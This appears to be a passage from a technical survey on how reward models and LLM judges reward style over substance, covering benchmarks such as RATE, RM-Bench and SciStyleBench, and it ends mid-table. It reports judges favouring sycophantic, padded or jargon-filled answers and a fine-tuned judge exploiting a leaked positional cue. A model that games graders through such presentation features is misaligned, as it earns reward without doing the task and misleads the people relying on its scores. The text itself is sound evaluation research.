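A model that rewrites an answer also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. GPT-4o almost always corrects typos, even when the prompt tells it to change one unrelated feature and nothing else. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of cleaner spelling as well as the effect of the feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites the answer twice. The second rewrite changes the feature back, and the test compares the two rewrites with each other because both have clean spelling.

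Let $R$ be the reward model's score, and let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be rewrites of answer $y$ that add or remove the feature. The effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\[4pt] R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

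In both cases, $\delta$ is the score with the feature minus the score without it, and neither line uses the original answer's score. The RATE estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all the answers.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a movie review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others clean. Two of their reviews received these scores:

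| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2.0 points for the first review (−7.6 against −5.6) and to have no effect for the second. The average penalty of 1.0 is entirely due to the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 for the first review and −0.1 for the second, for an average of −0.05. In the full dataset too, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

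GPT-4o also changed the meaning of the second review slightly, turning "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" so that the phrase would start with a vowel. The second rewrite kept the "ex", so the change is in both rewrites and cancels out too.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, as they are for typo correction, and that a side effect changes the score by the same number of points whether or not the answer has the feature. Length may well violate the first assumption. A model that lengthens an answer may add facts, as in the rewrite about exercise that mentioned cortisol, and a model that shortens one may drop them. The longer version would then have more substance, and a second rewrite wouldn't fix that.

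Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect of length than RATE did, and they conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. This conclusion fits the concern about regressions on leaderboard data, but it doesn't rule out length bias in every grader, since some judges preferred padded answers in Soumik's tests.

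### Comparing graders with readers

A rewriting test also needs a human baseline, because readers may rightly prefer some kinds of presentation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, includes one and tests five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

The test used 100 questions per feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and those for vagueness were mostly about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. As in RATE, the test compared the two rewrites. Four reward models and three judges graded the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, with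 the majority deciding.

For pair $i$, let $m_i = 1$ if the grader prefers the version with the feature, and $h_i = 1$ if most of the people do. The two main measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the grader picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A grader can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them, for example if both choose the flattering answer in half the pairs, but in different pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to people's, yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. The judges had a clearer bias, choosing the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

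The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with a reward model's preference (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

The jargon result also shows what rewriting adds to ordinary preference data. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. When a rewrite added jargon and little else, people chose it only about a fifth of the time. The questions and the people differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is what we would expect if jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise that readers value.

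The reward models' average miscalibration was 39.4%, but some of this is ordinary disagreement about taste. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six, so a fourth person would often have disagreed with the majority too. The vagueness result is different because the rewrite replaced specific claims with general ones, which changes what the answer says. A grader that prefers the vague version has missed a loss of substance, which is arguably worse than being swayed by presentation. The human judgments for vagueness also came from three of the researchers.

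Rewritten answers can also be used as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

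| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance, and they account for nearly all of the average gain. For structure and sycophancy, the training pushed the models' preference for the feature below people's. This is a predictable risk of the method, because the feature appears only in the losing answer of each new pair. The model therefore learns to penalize the feature, when the aim was to make the model treat it as people do. GPT-4o also rewrote only the losing answers, which brings back the problem RATE was meant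 to solve. A reward model could learn to penalize other traces of GPT-4o's rewriting along with the jargon.

### Test kits for judges

Anyone who uses a judge on a new task would have to repeat this work, so researchers have built tools that generate the tests automatically. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source kit from the RAND Corporation. The kit changes an answer's blank lines, spacing and indentation, paraphrases it, and makes it longer or shorter. It also submits identical copies and a version that should reverse the verdict. The researchers used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. In the Persuade benchmark, judges grade a school essay from 1 to 6, while in HarmBench and FORTRESS they mainly give yes-or-no verdicts about harmful answers. The figures below are the average share of cases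 in which the four judges gave the expected score.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three layout changes (range) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. The pattern holds on Persuade and HarmBench but reverses on FORTRESS. On Persuade, the judges gave the expected score less often for identical copies than for paraphrases. Rewording can't explain that result, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Each test used only about ten samples. The scoring rule also mixes accuracy with consistency, because a judge that gives the original and the reformatted essay the same wrong grade counts as failing. The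 26-point gap between identical copies and paraphrases on FORTRESS may be real, but confirming it would take a larger sample.

Another weakness of a fixed set of tests is that the right response to a rewrite depends on what the judge is scoring. Formatting should not affect a score for faithfulness to a source, but it may properly affect one for professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) therefore have an AI agent read the scoring instructions and invent suitable tests. For a toxicity score, the agent took a neutral summary of a council meeting and added a sentence that belittles a neighborhood association without swearing, which should not lower the score.

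GPT-5.2 then checked, by majority vote over three runs, whether each test suited the scoring instructions, whether the new text made the intended change, and whether the expected effect on the score applied. SANE produced 77 usable groups of tests for five kinds of score, compared with 21 from the RAND kit. SANE's tests found faults in all five kinds, while the RAND kit's found none in the scores for professionalism and toxicity.

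Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 judge models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and compared this ranking with the models' accuracy on human-labeled data. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the RAND kit. This is a good sign that SANE's tests measure something useful, although SANE also had three times as many test cases (165 against 55), which alone makes a ranking less noisy.

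The failure rate matters just as much to anyone automating rewriting tests. When SANE's tests suited the scoring instructions, the generated text made the intended change only 71% of the time, as judged by another model. Without that check, more than a quarter of the cases would have tested the wrong thing.

### A phrase that does no work

A rewriting test can isolate a single turn of phrase as well as properties of a whole answer, such as length and layout. One example is the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), whose English equivalent is a well-known mark of chatbot prose. The construction is useful when it rules out an obvious cause, as in "the bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" after someone says that upgrading the processor didn't help. If nobody has mentioned the processor, "not the CPU" denies something nobody suggested.

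In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) collected answers to Chinese prompts from five commercial models. The models used the "not X but Y" construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a set of human texts did. The researchers classified 307 uses by whether the context raised X as a possibility and whether rejecting X told the reader anything. They judged 45.9% of the uses to be useful, 52.8% correct but unnecessary, and 1.3% wrong. They then made edited versions of the answers, including one that reversed the order ("Y, not X") and one that kept only Y.

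If a judge likes the construction that denies X before asserting Y because it helps the reader, it should prefer the original more strongly where the correction is useful. Peng and colleagues found no such pattern in two recent judges. They measured preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie. When nothing in the context had raised X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the original at 0.630 against the version with only Y, and GPT-6.1-sol scored it at 0.519. The scores were almost identical when the correction was useful, with differences from −0.002 to 0.005 and confidence intervals that all included zero. Context therefore made no detectable difference to either judge, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a sizable preference for the construction.

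One of the answers, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, said that he won not because he finally won but because of twenty years of effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". The same model had also produced the first labels for the 307 uses, which were then audited. Apparently, the model could tell useful corrections from unnecessary ones when a prompt took it through the criteria, but it didn't apply the distinction when it chose between answers.

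Three of the five reward models that Peng and colleagues tested also preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" where the correction was unnecessary, choosing it in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference, and the fifth preferred "Y, not X". In two public preference datasets, the winning answers were 15% and 27% more likely than the losing ones to contain the construction, so training on such data could teach a model to use it. The study has no human baseline for the preference, and some readers may enjoy the rhetoric in sports commentary. The results show only that the judges' preference didn't depend on whether the correction was needed.

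### When paraphrase makes no detectable difference

Some judges do not respond to rewording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and have to identify the step that caused the failure. In 285 runs of an agent that plays text games, another model paraphrased the agent's reasoning at the faulty step but was not told that the step was faulty. As a control, it also paraphrased the step before. People reviewed 60 of the paraphrases and found 56 equivalent to the originals and 4 slightly different.

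Paraphrasing the faulty step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to +4.9) and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4 points. The control lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. None of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the other studies. The judge had to find an error with a definite location, and elegant wording doesn't change which step went wrong. A quality score has no comparable fixed answer. The paraphrases were also neutral, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately added features that graders were likely to reward. Finally, the result is for average accuracy, so individual answers could still have changed in both directions.

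The same study shows that a judge can pass a paraphrase test and still rely on a surface feature. In the game logs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step, which accidentally revealed where the error was. Xu and Gao fine-tuned four small judges on these logs, and each then found at least 99.7% of the errors. When they filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the judges' accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 points. Paraphrasing the faulty step did not lower the accuracy of the two fine-tuned judges given that test, because the reasoning still stopped in the same place.

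### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

Low run-to-run variation makes a rewriting test more sensitive, but it isn't evidence that a judge is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) draws on about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for repeating their verdict on the same pair, but they also had the strongest position bias of the 21. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a fair judge should choose each position equally often, but Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Repeating the comparison would mostly reproduce this error.

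Norman and colleagues report that verbosity bias was almost absent in all 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. But they measured it on existing answers, without rewriting them. The correlation for Llama 3.3 70B was only 0.0011, although the same model tended to prefer answers that Soumik had lengthened without adding facts. A preference for padding can go undetected in ordinary answers if the longer ones are sometimes worse in other ways.

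A judge can give stable verdicts that match people's preferences and still fail to identify the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges in chance-corrected agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

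## Tests that set good content in bad prose against bad content in good prose

Rewriting tests check whether a grader ignores wording, but not whether it catches mistakes. A conflict test pairs better content in a worse presentation with worse content in a better one, so a grader that relies on presentation picks the wrong answer.

In ordinary benchmarks, the better answers can also differ in format. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that RewardBench includes math questions on which the preferred answer often puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could often pick the preferred answer by looking for the box.

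### Factual errors against bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early test that set content against prose, using deliberately flawed answers. They chose 40 questions that need no expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways. Six answers were about 100 words long. One was correct, and three had factual errors (a single minor error, several minor ones, or several major ones). The other two had correct facts but were written in the style of English learners, one with spelling mistakes and the other with serious grammatical errors. The remaining six followed the same plan at about 50 words.

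The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors it was supposed to make, so Wu and Aji reviewed every answer and edited some by hand.

GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

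$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
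| Correct, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

All four groups rated the correct, well-written answers highest. But both models rated correct answers in bad grammar below answers with several major errors. GPT-4's ratings imply that the correct answer with bad grammar would beat the one with major errors only 37% of the time, compared with 78% for the experts' ratings. The judges' prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria, but not grammar.

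The models' preference for longer answers is easier to defend, because detail was one of the criteria in the prompt. GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors above correct answers half as long, while the experts rated the two about equally. The crowd workers hardly distinguished any of the answers and rated those with major errors slightly above those with bad grammar, so their votes would be a poor standard for judging whether a model takes factual accuracy into account.

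Wu and Aji's remedy is the Multi-Elo Rating System, which asks separately which answer is more accurate, which is more helpful and which has better language. Each question produces its own set of ratings. GPT-4 gave these:

| Answer | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1158 | 1009 | 1199 |
| Several minor factual errors | 993 | 1248 | 1200 |
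| Several major factual errors | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Correct, bad grammar | 1018 | 908 | 560 |

On accuracy, the ungrammatical answers now beat those with major errors by 224 points, which implies a 78% win rate. Short correct answers also moved well ahead of longer ones with several minor errors. But bad grammar still seems to have affected the accuracy ratings, since correct but ungrammatical answers scored 182 points below correct answers in good English. GPT-4 wrote the ungrammatical answers from scratch, so they may also have contained less information.

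The separation worked less well when a single prompt asked for all three verdicts. The accuracy rating of the ungrammatical answers fell from 1018 to 911, and answers with one minor error overtook short correct ones. Separate questions did little to help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct answers at 963.

Wu and Aji recommend against combining the three ratings because nobody has established how much each should count. That is reasonable when studying a model, but a training reward usually has to be a single number, so its designer still has to decide how many grammatical mistakes are as bad as one false claim.

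According to Ji and colleagues, LLMBar, a later benchmark from 2024, tests whether judges resist answers that are convincing only on the surface. It makes bad content attractive instead of making good content unattractive.

### RM-Bench's nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how reward models rank the same two contents when their presentations are swapped, a comparison missing from Wu and Aji's results. It has about 1,300 questions on chat, math, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown.

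One of the examples is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to an answer that wrongly named quantum entanglement instead. When the wrong answer included an extra clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", its score rose to 4.66. The empty clause therefore added 0.19 points, compared with 0.01 for getting the physics right.

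Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

For each cell, accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer gets the higher reward. Normal accuracy averages the three cells on the diagonal, where the styles match. Easy accuracy averages the cells where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy averages those where the wrong answer does.

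A simple model helps with reading the three figures. Suppose a reward is the sum of points for content and a bonus $b$ for the more elaborate style. Let $D$ be the right answer's advantage in content points, which varies from question to question and is negative when the reward model mistakes the wrong answer for the better one. Then

$$\text{Easy} = P(D > -b), \qquad \text{Normal} = P(D > 0), \qquad \text{Hard} = P(D > b)$$

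With a positive bonus, easy accuracy is at least as high as normal accuracy, and hard accuracy is no higher than normal accuracy. Without the bonus, all three would be equal. Correcting for style can therefore raise hard accuracy only to the level of normal accuracy, and any further gain has to come from getting better at recognizing right answers. Hard accuracy drops below 50% when the bonus exceeds the median content advantage.

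The best reward model in the 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs (where the styles matched) and 46.6% of hard pairs, which is worse than random guessing.

High hard accuracy isn't necessarily good either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model, had the highest hard accuracy among the top 20 (69.4%) but scored only 57.5% on easy pairs. In the simple model, this corresponds to a negative bonus, a preference for short or plain answers. A grader that always chose the less elaborate answer would get 100% on hard pairs and 0% on easy ones without evaluating the content of either answer.

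RM-Bench also shows that scoring accuracy separately, as Wu and Aji suggest, is of little use if the grader can't find the error. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones on safety questions, but in math and code the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

### Reward models since 2024

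Accuracy on hard pairs improved a great deal within a year. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, had people and language models check them, and trained eight reward models on the best 26 million. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective, with no term for style. An experimental version, also trained on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 93.5% on hard pairs.

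In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used a smaller intervention to test the effect of removing only a reward model's preference for style. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on easy, normal and hard pairs. They then reweighted the training pairs to make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and retrained it.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
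|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Same, with the discarded pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original weights on the data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, new weights on the data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

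The new weights raised Gemma's hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered its easy accuracy by 14.0, while normal accuracy fell slightly. This is roughly what the simple model predicts if the bonus for style shrinks and the ability to recognize right answers stays the same. The drop on easy pairs is not necessarily a problem, because some of the earlier successes came from style. But Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench, so RM-Bench is not an independent test of them. On RewardBench 2, which they kept for validation, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

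The Skywork models improved on all three kinds of pairs. The best one's normal accuracy is 22 points above the 2024 leader's, so it is much better at recognizing right answers as well as less dependent on style. One reason for caution is that Skywork's training pairs, which come from more than 40 public sources, may overlap with RM-Bench, whose questions come from public sets such as AlpacaEval and MATH. The training data also can't fully explain the improvement, since the same 26 million pairs produced a hard accuracy of 70.1% with one 8-billion-parameter base model and 86.5% with another.

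Some newer methods still score lower than older ones. Generative reward models write out an evaluation before they give a verdict, and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports a hard accuracy of 70.7% for one with 32 billion parameters. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) trained a model to list the differences between two answers and set aside the immaterial ones before judging. That model averages 76.1% across RM-Bench, with 92.4% on safety but 63.2% on code. The Skywork reward model built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 82.6% in 2025.

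RM-Bench varies only length and markdown, so a high score doesn't rule out other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests graders for 12 kinds of bias and finds that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 remains highly susceptible to several of them.

There is some evidence that a reward model's RM-Bench score predicts how well language models trained against it perform. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested this with four reward models. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the trained models' performance on math, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. With so few reward models, the p-value was 0.07.

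### Hollow research ideas in grand language

Research ideas have no answer key, so a conflict test has to create its own differences in quality. Ji and colleagues did this with SciStyleBench. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 produce the variants, for a total of 15 versions of each idea:

| What differs | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference versions | Original text, paraphrase, plain version without rhetoric |
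| Presentation | Verbose, grand narrative, overconfident, emphasis on novelty, emphasis on applications, and "ultimate hype", which combines three of these |
| Content | Hollow (supporting substance removed), flawed (logic weakened), enriched (substance added) |
| Both | Hollow with a grand narrative and claims of novelty, flawed and overconfident, enriched and verbose |

Judges scored each version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. They scored it once with no background literature, once with papers from the same field, and once with papers retrieved for that idea.

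The benchmark has three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average distance between the score of a restyled idea and the score of its paraphrase:

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,J(I_{\text{styled}}) - J(I_{\text{paraphrase}})\,\big|$$

The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both terms, but that score cancels out. A low SBI is good. The formula uses absolute values, so the index rises whether a judge rewards or penalizes hype. Random variation between runs also raises it.

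The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) and the Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) are both shares of pairs in which the better idea gets the higher score:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{sub}}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in Q_{\text{sub}}} \mathbb{1}[J(a) > J(b)], \qquad \text{AWR} = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{adv}}|}\sum_{(h,l)\in Q_{\text{adv}}} \mathbb{1}[J(h) > J(l)]$$

The pairs in $Q_{\text{sub}}$ set enriched ideas against plain ones, and plain ideas against hollow or flawed ones. Each pair in $Q_{\text{adv}}$ sets a strong idea in plain language against a weak one in persuasive language. A tie counts as a failure in both, so a judge that gives every idea the same score fails every pair.

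Across four general-purpose judges and the three background settings, direct judging averaged an SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 0.504 and an AWR of 0.554. Restyling an idea changed its scores by more than half a point on average, and the judges gave the stronger idea a higher score only about half the time. Some of the remaining cases may have been ties, so this is not quite the same as guessing.

Ji and colleagues then added SciStyleExtractor, a small model that processes the idea before the judge does. It classifies the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral presentation, and writes an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. The judge stays unchanged. In training, a teacher judge received ideal notes on style, and the extractor learned to write notes that led a student judge to give similar scores. With the extractor, the averages were 0.501, 0.759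 and 0.899.

| Judge | SBI, direct → extractor | SRR, direct → extractor | AWR, direct → extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

The extractor improved both rates for every judge, but its effect on SBI was mixed. The two larger judges became more sensitive to style, and without Llama-3.1-8B the average SBI would have risen slightly. The extractor therefore mainly helped judges recognize better ideas. The published error figures imply that each rate comes from 100 pairs, so a single rate is uncertain by up to about five points, but most of the gains are much larger. It is less clear how the extractor would handle an unfamiliar kind of hype, since it was trained on the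 same kinds of variants used in the test.

When a strong language model wrote the notes instead, the averages suggested the same overcorrection as in the earlier example with Qwen3.5-4B. AWR rose to 0.853, close to the extractor's result, but SBI rose to 0.999 and SRR was only 0.560. Asking a judge to think about style before scoring barely changed the averages (0.581, 0.551 and 0.571).

SRR can also mislead on its own. Enriched ideas are probably longer than plain ones, so a judge that rewards length could get many of those pairs right. It would do worse on SBI, because it would also give the verbose versions higher scores. A judge has to do well on all three measures before we can conclude that it responds to substance.

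The direct judges did slightly better on the conflict pairs than on the ordinary ones (0.554 against 0.504), which doesn't fit the idea that persuasive language beats substance. The conflict pairs may have had larger differences in content, or the judges may have already discounted hype. RM-Bench avoids this ambiguity by using the same two pieces of content in its normal and hard comparisons.

### Typos, clumsy grammar and non-native phrasing

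The "bad" prose in most conflict tests, such as a short answer in RM-Bench or an unadorned idea in SciStyleBench, is plain and may be well written. Few studies have tested how models score correct answers that contain typos or awkward English, although this matters for anyone who knows a subject better than the language they write in.

Wu and Aji's learner answers are one such test, and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) reports a more controlled one. Jadhav built a set of 180 student answers in math, programming and essay writing, with versions that added grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing without changing the correctness of the content. In essays, non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 points in one result and 0.90 in another, even when the grader was told not to penalize style. In math and programming, most of the differences were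 not statistically significant.

This difference between subjects is plausible because a grader can check the result of a math answer, whereas the quality of an essay depends partly on its language. The essay penalty may therefore be partly legitimate, which makes the math result more informative about bias. The math result is encouraging, but it comes from a small study.

The other evidence is less direct:

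- *Short answers in German.* *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes lowered the rating of a German exam answer because of its grammar and spelling, which didn't happen with English answers.
- *Essays by non-native speakers.* *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found larger scoring errors for non-native speakers when the model had correctly identified them as non-native. The essays were real ones, so they differed in many ways besides phrasing.
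- *English proficiency tests.* A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human raters toward writers from four language groups, and most lenient toward German speakers, in a 2025 study that *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes. These essays test English itself, so language is part of the substance.

There is even less evidence on reward models. In RATE's movie-review example, a review's score rose two points when a rewrite removed its typos, but the experiment used typos only to check the method. Adding typos to the correct answers in RM-Bench would be easy, and it would directly test whether a reward model scores a well-written wrong answer higher than a correct one with typos.

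### What the constructed pairs can miss

Models wrote nearly all the answers in these tests, so unrequested changes are a problem here too. In a human check of SciStyleBench, 97.5% of the paraphrases kept the original substance, but only 87.5% of the most heavily decorated versions ("ultimate hype") did, so some of the SBI may reflect differences in content. RM-Bench rewrites each answer in one direction only, so it lacks RATE's correction for the rewriter's side effects.

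A grader may also choose an answer because it recognizes which model wrote it, rather than because it judges the content correctly. For RM-Bench's harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the right answers, which refuse, and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the wrong ones, which comply. Using different models may have made the safety questions easier, although refusals and compliant answers also differ greatly in content.

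Injected errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Ten cups of coffee a day is obviously bad advice, but one of Wu and Aji's minor errors was an invented meditation teacher called John Zen, whom a judge without a search engine could hardly check. RM-Bench uses both injected and natural errors. For chat questions, GPT-4o inserted errors into correct answers, while for math and code the benchmark uses mistakes GPT-4o made when it tried to answer correctly. The 2024 Skywork model's hard accuracy was 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, well below its overall 46.6%. This may be because natural errors are harder to spot, but math and code are also harder to check. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and its mistakes may not resemble those of the stronger models that graders now evaluate.

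The most serious problem with RM-Bench is that its short answers are summaries. In chat, the correct answers average 351 tokens in the plain-text version and 40 in the short version. If the longer answer contains one error and nine useful facts, a model that prefers it to a single correct sentence isn't necessarily biased toward style. Removing markdown also seems to have removed content. In the safety questions, the correct answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, although GPT-4o had instructions not to alter the content.

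Summaries can also remove the error. Suppose GPT-4o shortened both answers about boiling water, one giving the correct 93°C and the other 83°C, to "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower." The two summaries would be identical, so a grader couldn't tell which answer was right.

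## Telling the grader to score content only

People who use a commercial model as a judge can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions or the text it reads. They can tell the judge to ignore style, ask it for separate content and language scores, or have it answer yes-or-no questions about content instead of giving an overall impression. They can also give it a reference answer. Before the judge reads an answer, they can strip the formatting or reduce the answer to a list of claims. These methods take less work than training a new grader, but they only work if the judge follows the instructions and can check the content.

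### From an overall score to a content rubric

Take the earlier question about why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A holistic prompt might ask the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality, considering accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and level of detail. A content-only rubric could give one point for each yes to these questions:

1. Does the answer say that air pressure falls with altitude?
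2. Does it say that water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air?
3. Does it conclude that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain?
4. Is every temperature it gives correct? (Reference: about 93°C at 2,000 meters.)

| Version | What the holistic prompt could credit | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
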